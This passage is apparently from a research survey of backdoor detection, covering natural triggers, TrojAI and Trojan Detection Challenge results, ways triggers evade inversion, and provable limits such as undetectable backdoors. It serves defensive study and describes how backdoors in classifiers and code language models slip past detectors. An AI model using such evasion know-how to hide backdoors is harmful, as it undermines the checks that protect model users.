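The paper explains this with a linear classifier. Suppose a detector looks for the input of length 1 that gives each class its highest score, and flags a class whose highest score is unusually large. A clean class with weights (3, 0) reaches 3. A backdoored class with weights (2, 1.5) reaches only 2.5, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If clean pictures of both classes vary only along the first axis, the second axis contains none of their ordinary features. Restricting the search to the second axis lowers the clean class's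 highest score to 0 and the backdoored class's to 1.5.

In a deep network, the method first learns which features belong to class t. It uses ten clean pictures of that class to find a mask v that keeps the features the network needs to recognise them, and leaves out features that aren't enough on their own. It then adds a penalty to the search:

C(z) = average of max(0, cos(S(z), v·S(x))),

where z is the candidate input, S gives the features in the last convolutional layer, and the average covers the clean pictures x of class t. The maximum with 0 means that the penalty applies only when the candidate resembles the class.

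This penalty works with several detectors. MMBD, for example, looks for an input with the largest possible margin between the score g of the suspected class and the highest other score, without using any clean pictures. With the penalty, the search minimises

−[gₜ(z) − max gₖ(z)] + λ·C(z),

where the maximum is over the other classes k and λ is 400. A class whose margin is still unusually large is the likely target. Neural Cleanse and the pairwise search of Xiang and colleagues keep their own objectives and add the same penalty to each altered picture.

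For each data set, Yang and colleagues trained ten clean networks and ten backdoored networks per attack. They scanned each network five times with different random starts. The table shows the share of scans that wrongly flagged a clean network, before and after adding the penalty.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 14% → 4% | 24% → 14% | 22% → 12% |
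| Neural Cleanse | 28% → 30% | 38% → 26% | 90% → 72% |
| Pairwise search | 38% → 28% | 58% → 34% | 0% → 0% |

The penalty mostly reduced false alarms, but each figure comes from only ten networks, so small differences mean little. The penalty also helped find weak backdoors, which the researchers made by poisoning as few pictures as the attack allowed. For a patch that made networks classify one CIFAR-10 class as another, MMBD's detection rate rose from 66% to 96%, though Neural Cleanse's fell from 94% to 90%.

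An attacker could try to defeat the penalty by building the trigger from the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues tested this with "dog" as the target class and a trigger cut from a picture of a dog's face. MMBD with the penalty still detected 90% of the backdoors when the face was blended in at 80% strength, and a larger share at lower strengths. This is encouraging, but they tested only one trigger on one data set.

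### How many clean models do detectors get wrong?

Ex-Ray reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round have natural triggers. This figure probably refers to the 218 models (39%) that ABS flagged on its own. The TrojAI programme's researchers found far fewer suspicious models because they counted only the clean test models that at least half of the teams misclassified with their best entries. In round 2, this gave two of 72 models, or 3%.

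The two figures are compatible. ABS ran on models released for training, with a generous size limit, while the teams could tune their entries before submitting them for the test. A natural trigger that fools ABS also may not fool half of the other detectors. Neither figure is a direct count of natural triggers, because a detector can be wrong for other reasons.

In nine of the first twelve rounds, these widely misjudged models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models, and in the other three they made up 1% to 3%. To find out what they had in common, the researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, and the misjudged models tended to have trained on larger perturbations. In round 5, that setting and others stood out, and half of the misjudged models had used the same data set,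 one of 11.

This is surprising, because TrojAI's organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to move the classes apart and suppress natural triggers. Liu and colleagues found that ABS had a lower false alarm rate in that round. But the rounds differed in other ways, and many round 4 models with strong adversarial training didn't cause false alarms, so it's unclear whether adversarial training itself causes them.

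The programme's researchers then tested for natural triggers directly, on round 11 models that recognise traffic signs. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background. The small patches on signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the planted polygons. They ran each attack five times on each model, clean or poisoned.

At first, the small patches on signs seemed to work better on some poisoned models than on clean ones, but many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Among those that worked more than 80% of the time on a source class with a planted trigger, 73% made the model classify images as the trigger's target class. Once the researchers removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models behaved similarly.

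The remaining small patches on signs succeeded at most 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The content of the patch also mattered. Black squares and random noise had no effect in the background at any size, although some black patches on the sign changed labels.

The researchers concluded that natural triggers weren't distorting the competition's results. That seems fair for round 11, where only one of 108 clean models was mistaken for a backdoored one by at least half of the teams. The round 11 result is weaker evidence about rounds with many similar classes, such as round 2, where Liu and colleagues found their examples.

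### Natural triggers in code models

Language models that read code can have natural triggers in the names of variables and functions. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for these triggers in 44 combinations of model, task and target output. Each trigger is a string of one or several words that replaces an existing name without changing what the program does.

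The results varied widely. When the task was to detect security flaws in code, triggers changed 62% or 74% of UniXcoder's answers, depending on the direction of the change, but only 3% or 10% of CodeT5's. Triggers meant to reverse a key word in a summary of the code, such as "open" and "close", worked between 1% and 22% of the time. At the low end, these triggers seem too weak to be called backdoors. Planted triggers, by contrast, worked almost every time in the flaw-detection task.

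Uneven training data explain part of the effect. Chen and colleagues looked for words that occurred unusually often with the target output, and in the search and summary tasks they found at least one in every trigger they examined. For searches about files, one trigger was "align_FN_loads_sam_filename". Code with this name inserted ranked on average 31% of the way down the search results. Removing "filename" from the trigger moved the code to 41% of the way down, while removing other words usually had little effect. Words like "filename" were weak triggers by themselves. Changing training settings, such as the learning rate, had little effect on a flaw-detection trigger.

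But "filename" is a sensible clue that code deals with files. Chen and colleagues say that a strongly predictive feature isn't a natural backdoor if the task justifies using it. For example, the function "strcpy" can be a real sign of unsafe code. They look for abnormal reliance on a feature, but concede that the line between normal and abnormal reliance isn't always clear.

### Is such an alarm an error?

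Liu and colleagues treat these alarms as errors. They argue that a model's creators "should not be blamed" for the small features that will always distinguish two similar birds. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which are useful only if false warnings are rare. The distinction also matters to a buyer, who should reject a model with a planted backdoor but can use one with a natural trigger carefully or improve its training data.

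Tao and colleagues see natural triggers as vulnerabilities, like accidental bugs in software. An attacker who finds one can exploit it without touching the training data, and some of the triggers they found were smaller than typical planted ones. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) likewise recommends repairing them, starting with the most dangerous confusions, such as a network classifying a "no entry" sign as permission to proceed. It reports that natural triggers in clean digit, traffic-sign and face classifiers worked 74% to 90% of the time before repair and less than 0.3% of the time afterward.

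After a network is repaired against one trigger, a new search may still find others. Liu and colleagues repaired five clean and five backdoored networks, then searched again. The average trigger size rose from 26 to 60 in the clean networks and from 19 to 97 in the backdoored ones. The clean networks also lost more accuracy, 2.8 percentage points compared with 1.0 for the backdoored ones. Natural triggers therefore seem harder to remove, perhaps because the network needs some of the same features to tell the classes apart.

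Whether the alarm is an error depends on what the user wants to know. A natural trigger is a false alarm if the user is checking whether a supplier tampered with the model. But if the model will be used in a car, a sticker that reliably changes a stop sign's label is dangerous regardless of how the weakness arose. Filtering out natural triggers helps users check for tampering but can hide information they need to decide whether the model is reliable. Liu and colleagues suggest that publishers state how similar a model's classes are, so that users know where to expect natural triggers.

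## How often do detectors miss a backdoor, and which assumptions fail?

The best trigger searches in TrojAI's official tests gave a backdoored image classifier a higher score than a clean one about nine times in ten. A detector that good would probably miss about a quarter of the backdoors if the defender accepted false alarms on 10% of clean models. Detectors can miss far more when the trigger differs from the kind they search for. In theory, an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test can find.

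### Results on hidden test models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored TrojAI. According to the agency's programme summary, *TrojAI*, the aim was to detect backdoors in finished models before anyone deployed them. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

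In a typical round, the organisers published one set of labelled models and kept two other sets secret, a test set and a holdout set. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST, the US standards institute, ran on the test set without internet access. Teams could submit about twice a day, which might let them gradually tune their detectors to the test set. The organisers used the holdout set to check for this. They also published fewer models over time, from 1,000 in the first image round to 12 in the first language-model round, to encourage more general methods.

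The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for three teams. A dash means that they list no result.

| Task | Rounds | Purdue University | Indiana University | SRI International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text | 5 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.85 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | – | – | 1.00 |
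| Malware and network traffic | 2 | – | – | 0.71–0.99 |
| Language models | 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The teams' results could differ widely on the same models. In the February 2021 image round, Indiana scored an AUC of 0.61 and SRI scored 0.93.

The table probably makes trigger inversion look more reliable than it is. It covers only 17 rounds, and Reese and colleagues say the approach gave acceptable results in "more than half" of all rounds, so the table may omit some of the harder ones. Some of SRI's best scores also came from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. Its detector for game-playing agents measures how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affect its decisions, and its language-model detector looks for text that the model has memorised unusually well.

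We can calculate a detector's miss rate from its AUC and false positive rate if we assume that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread. Under that assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 misses 27% of backdoors at a 10% false positive rate and 40% at a 5% rate. With an AUC of 0.61, it misses 81% and 89%.

### Good rankings with bad probabilities

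TrojAI also recorded cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In the August 2020 image round, Indiana's detector ranked models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19. A few wrong answers given with near certainty can cause this, because a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 2.3, while one given with 99.9999% confidence scores 13.8.

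A detector can also rank models perfectly while giving cautious scores. Purdue's detector completely separated the backdoored language models from the clean ones, but its cross-entropy was 0.32, about the same as giving every correct answer a probability of 73%. A user therefore can't read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of a backdoor. They need results on other models of the same kind to choose a sensible cut-off, and someone checking an unfamiliar download may not have them.

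Detectors also tended to specialise in one round's models. When the test team ran detectors from image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other rounds, one team's round 3 entries did poorly on both, despite doing well on their own round. Purdue's team, working with Rutgers University, improved in this respect, and some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. The round 4 detectors that the test team examined more closely often did better on the published models than on the secret ones, but not clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set.

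### What combining detectors gained

Weight analysis sometimes detects backdoors better than trigger search does, and sometimes worse. On the September 2022 image models, a simple linear classifier of model weights had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for SRI's trigger search. On the February 2023 object detectors, no version of the weight method exceeded 0.56, while Purdue's trigger search had an AUC of 0.93.

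This suggests that combining detectors should help, but TrojAI's experiments gave mixed results. One group used regression to combine the scores of submitted detectors. The combinations often did well on the test models used to fit them, but less well on the holdout. Cross-entropy changed between the two sets by an average of 13% for the best single detectors and 60% for the more complex of the two kinds of combination. The researchers concluded that the single detectors were more reliable. Many detectors gave similar scores, with an average correlation above 0.6, so combining them could repeat their shared mistakes.

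Another group had more success with random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. The forests improved detection, especially when they included detectors from several teams. A tree can use one team's detector to correct another's. In one small tree, when an almost binary detector scored a model as probably clean, another team's detector checked it too. Of the 136 models that passed both checks, 130 were clean.

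### A competition with harder backdoors

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition with backdoors designed to be harder to detect than usual. The main detection task used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored with patches or blended patterns as triggers. In other tasks, entrants had to identify a backdoor's target class or mark the trigger's location. The table compares the winners with the best of the older detectors the organisers ran.

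| Task | Measure | Best older detector | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect an entrant's evasive backdoors | AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

The last row is from a final round that used an entry from a separate contest in evading detection. In that contest, the best AUC among three standard detectors was 0.493 on the winning backdoors, compared with 0.941 on ordinary ones. In the final round, however, new detectors perfectly separated clean digit classifiers from ones with evasive backdoors. A backdoor that evades today's detectors may therefore still be detectable.

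A defender may not match these near-perfect scores on an unfamiliar model, because entrants in the main detection task could learn from 1,000 labelled networks with the same kinds of backdoor. Every backdoor also sent pictures from all classes to a single target class. Even the best entry located triggers poorly, so a detector may reliably flag a backdoored model but give little evidence that a person can check.

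### How researchers test their own defences

Most published results on a defence come from the people who designed it. A 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covered 183 papers on backdoor defences, including methods for filtering training data and repairing models. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet collection. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches, and few included clean-label attacks. Almost no papers tested an attacker who knew about the defence.

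Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on a selection of these defences. The results varied greatly with the set-up, and some defences did much worse on harder data or against stealthier attacks than their papers suggested. High detection rates on small images are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence works on larger systems. The review also found that papers almost never report computing time or memory, although a defence that needs too much of either may be unusable.

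### A trigger of the wrong shape

Reese and colleagues list several conditions that make trigger inversion less reliable. One is a trigger that is large or inconsistent. A search for small patches may then find nothing or return a wrong answer with high confidence.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows this with InverTune, a method for repairing backdoored versions of CLIP. InverTune computes a patch that disrupts the model's predictions, adds it to clean pictures, and takes the most frequent prediction as the backdoor's target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and uses the trigger to repair the model.

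InverTune correctly identified "banana" as the target of a backdoor triggered by a local patch, with 76.3% of the predictions being "banana". Wang and colleagues then replaced the patch with a change spread over the whole picture and kept the same target. InverTune wrongly identified "screen", with 73.0% of the predictions, so the wrong answer looked almost as convincing as the right one.

The mistake also weakened the repair, which lowered the attack success rate only from 93.8% to 72.6%. When Wang and colleagues gave InverTune the correct target and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3.5%. With another backdoor whose trigger covered the whole picture, InverTune identified the target as "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and 55.7% of attacks still worked after the repair.

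A defender can respond by searching for more than one kind of change. Wang and colleagues used 256 clean pictures to search for the local patches and faint whole-picture changes that most altered the model's internal representation, without specifying the target class. The table shows how much more each kind of change raised the target's average probability than a random change did, and where the target ranked among 1,000 classes by increase in probability.

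| True trigger | Local patch | Whole-picture change |
|---|---|---|
| Local patch | 3.43 points, ranked 1st | 0.11 points, ranked 147th |
| Whole-picture change | 0.03 points, ranked 218th | 30.61 points, ranked 1st |

The search didn't need the trigger's exact size or position. The patch that exposed the local trigger was twice as wide as the trigger and was in the centre of the picture, while the trigger was in a corner. But both models had backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a clean model would also have a class that stands out.

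GARD uses both kinds of change to repair models, and it cut the attack success rate to below 1% for all 12 combinations of attack and network design. Without the local patches, 99.8% of attacks with a local trigger succeeded. Searching internal features can also cover more kinds of trigger, though it can miss simple patches.

### Triggers that work on only some inputs

Many detectors also assume that a trigger works on images from every class. When the trigger worked on only one source class, the attribution detector of Sikka and colleagues did little better than guessing. K-Arm, which can search pairs of source and target classes, remained accurate in TrojAI's second round, even though some backdoors there had only one or two source classes. Every backdoor in the Trojan Detection Challenge worked on all classes, so the challenge did not test for this weakness.

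A backdoor can also require two triggers at once. In a model that answers written questions about pictures, an attacker can make the backdoor depend on both a visual trigger and a word in the question. A search that changes only the picture or only the text can't activate it. Reese and colleagues describe a detector, TIJO, that searches for both triggers together. For the visual trigger, it searches over the features of objects detected in the picture rather than over pixels, because a separate program extracts those features and makes a pixel search difficult. On a set of models with two-part triggers, TIJO raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

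### More than one trigger

Trigger inversion can also work less well when several triggers lead to the same target. Finding any one of them is enough to reject the model, but a repair based on that trigger may leave the others working.

When a model has several target classes, a detector that looks for a single outlier class may not find one. This is why Neural Cleanse missed the trapdoors that Shan and colleagues planted in every class. A fixed cut-off for each class, like K-Arm's for mask size, avoids comparing the classes, but the defender must know what size is normal for that kind of model.

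There is little independent evidence on whether multiple triggers make backdoors harder to detect. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, each backdoored model had one or more triggers, and SRI's AUC was 0.86, its lowest on any image round. That round also differed from earlier ones in other ways, so the extra triggers may not explain the low score.

### Following the gradient to the trigger

A gradient search works best if an imperfect copy of the trigger still has some effect. Reese and colleagues report that, in existing attacks, a backdoored network's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, so the search can improve an imperfect copy step by step. Their description is inconsistent about whether slow change helps or hinders the search, but the reading that it helps fits how such searches work. Researchers have shown that an attacker can make gradient searches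 fail without weakening the backdoor.

A backdoor that responds only to an exact trigger is similarly hard to detect. In object detectors with such backdoors, the patches that ODSCAN recovered often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while adversarial patches on clean models could work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also considers the model's confidence in each altered box. On 594 object detectors, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

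DeBackdoor doesn't use gradients, but it also improves a candidate trigger in small steps, so it still needs patches that nearly match the trigger to score better than random ones. BAIT avoids this requirement in language models because it doesn't search for the trigger.

### Too little clean data, or data that isn't clean

According to Abad and colleagues, defenders usually assume they have a trusted set of clean examples. GARD's repair depended heavily on the size of that set. With 20,000 clean pictures, it cut the success rates of two attacks to 0.82% and 0.63%. With 1,000, the rates were 14.6% and 87.6%.

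A single bad picture can also weaken a repair. Wang and colleagues added pictures with the trigger, labelled as the target class, to GARD's 20,000 clean ones. One such picture raised the attack's success rate after repair from 0.82% to 19.0%, two raised it to 68.7%, and 20 raised it to 98.8%. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem. This is a harsh test, because the set had only 20 clean pictures of the target class and GARD retrains the model on the whole set.

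A defence that only compares a suspicious picture with reference pictures may be less sensitive. SRI developed one that uses 300 reference pictures to correct a network's internal activations. With clean, relevant references, 17.8% of attacks succeeded. Unrelated references raised this to 29.0%, and replacing five of the 300 with triggered pictures raised it to 25.7%. When SRI included contaminated references in the defence's training, the rate was 19.8%.

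The clean data don't always have to cover every class. GARD worked equally well without pictures of the target class, and CLIP-Inspector found triggers using unrelated pictures. BackdoorIDS needs no clean data, but it produces many false alarms.

### A detector with a guarantee

All the results so far come from particular tests, and a new attack might behave differently. *CBD* proves that its detector always catches backdoors that meet certain conditions, even if the attacker controlled the whole training process.

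CBD takes one picture from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records how often the network assigns the noisy copies to each class. It averages these shares over all the pictures and uses the largest average as the model's score. In a network with four classes, if every noisy copy keeps its picture's original label, each class has an average share of 25% and the score is 0.25. In a backdoored network, the noise might move 40% of the copies from the other three classes into the target class. If all the target class's own copies stay there, the score is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

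To decide what score is suspicious, the defender trains clean models of the same design on a small set of clean pictures. With 100 such models and the usual settings, CBD raises an alarm if the suspect model's score exceeds a cut-off S, the 95th lowest of the clean models' scores.

The guarantee depends on how well the trigger survives noise. Let π be the share of noisy copies of a triggered picture that stay in the target class, taking the lowest value over the pictures. Let Δ be the largest size of the change that the trigger makes to any of them (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), and σ the standard deviation of the noise. CBD is certain to detect the backdoor if

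Δ < σ·[Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The reason is that moving from a triggered picture back to the clean one can lower the target's share only so far. The share around the clean picture must be at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ).

With π = 0.95 and Δ = σ = 1, the minimum is 0.74. If this holds for every picture, the average is also at least 0.74, so a cut-off of 0.5 guarantees an alarm. With π = 0.7, the minimum falls to 0.32, which is below the cut-off, so CBD might miss the backdoor.

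Faint triggers that resist noise are the most likely to meet these conditions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 48 colour values in a 4-by-4-pixel patch by 0.5 gives a Δ of 3.5, which is often too large. The guarantee also excludes triggers that work on only one source class, because π is close to zero for the other classes. The proof assumes a single trigger and a single target.

The table shows the share of backdoored networks that CBD detected and, in brackets, the share it was guaranteed to detect. There were 20 networks for each trigger and data set. These results use a more sensitive setting that ignores the highest fifth of the clean models' scores when choosing the cut-off.

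| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90% (15%) | 95% (65%) | 75% (25%) |
| Faint chessboard | 95% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 95% (35%) | 90% (80%) | 60% (40%) |
| None (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The false alarm rate is also bounded if the defender's own clean models tend to score at least as high as other clean models. With this more sensitive setting, the bound approaches 24% as the defender adds models.

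A model that passes CBD isn't certified as clean. CBD is guaranteed to detect certain backdoors, but whether the guarantee covers a backdoor depends on Δ and π, which the defender doesn't know for a trigger they have never seen.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and co-workers prove that some backdoors can pass every practical test if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. The security of much of cryptography depends on the same kind of assumption.

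One theorem covers a defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor that lets someone with a secret key change the label of any input by altering it slightly. No efficient algorithm that queries both the original and backdoored versions has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. The theorem doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the model itself.

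Another theorem covers a defender who can see all the weights and the training data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. The theorem applies only to particular learning methods that use random features. It doesn't show that an attacker could hide such a backdoor in every network, or that ordinary data poisoning produces one. Mazeika and colleagues cite the work as evidence that backdoors could become much harder to detect, but don't regard the question as settled.

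These theorems are consistent with CBD's guarantee because they concern different backdoors. CBD only submits noisy pictures and reads the labels. To score the backdoored version of a classifier differently from the original, it would have to find a noisy picture that the two label differently, which Goldwasser and co-workers prove is practically impossible. So whenever the original classifier would pass the test, a backdoor of this kind must fail CBD's conditions, meaning its trigger is too fragile under noise, too large, or both.

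A defender may be able to disable a fragile trigger without detecting it. CBD couldn't detect a warping trigger, but when Xiang and colleagues added noise to each picture 1,024 times and took a majority vote, the attack success rate fell quickly with little loss of accuracy. Goldwasser and co-workers also consider protecting a classifier by adding noise to its inputs. The noise has to be large enough to overcome the trigger, whose size the defender doesn't know, but too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on clean pictures.
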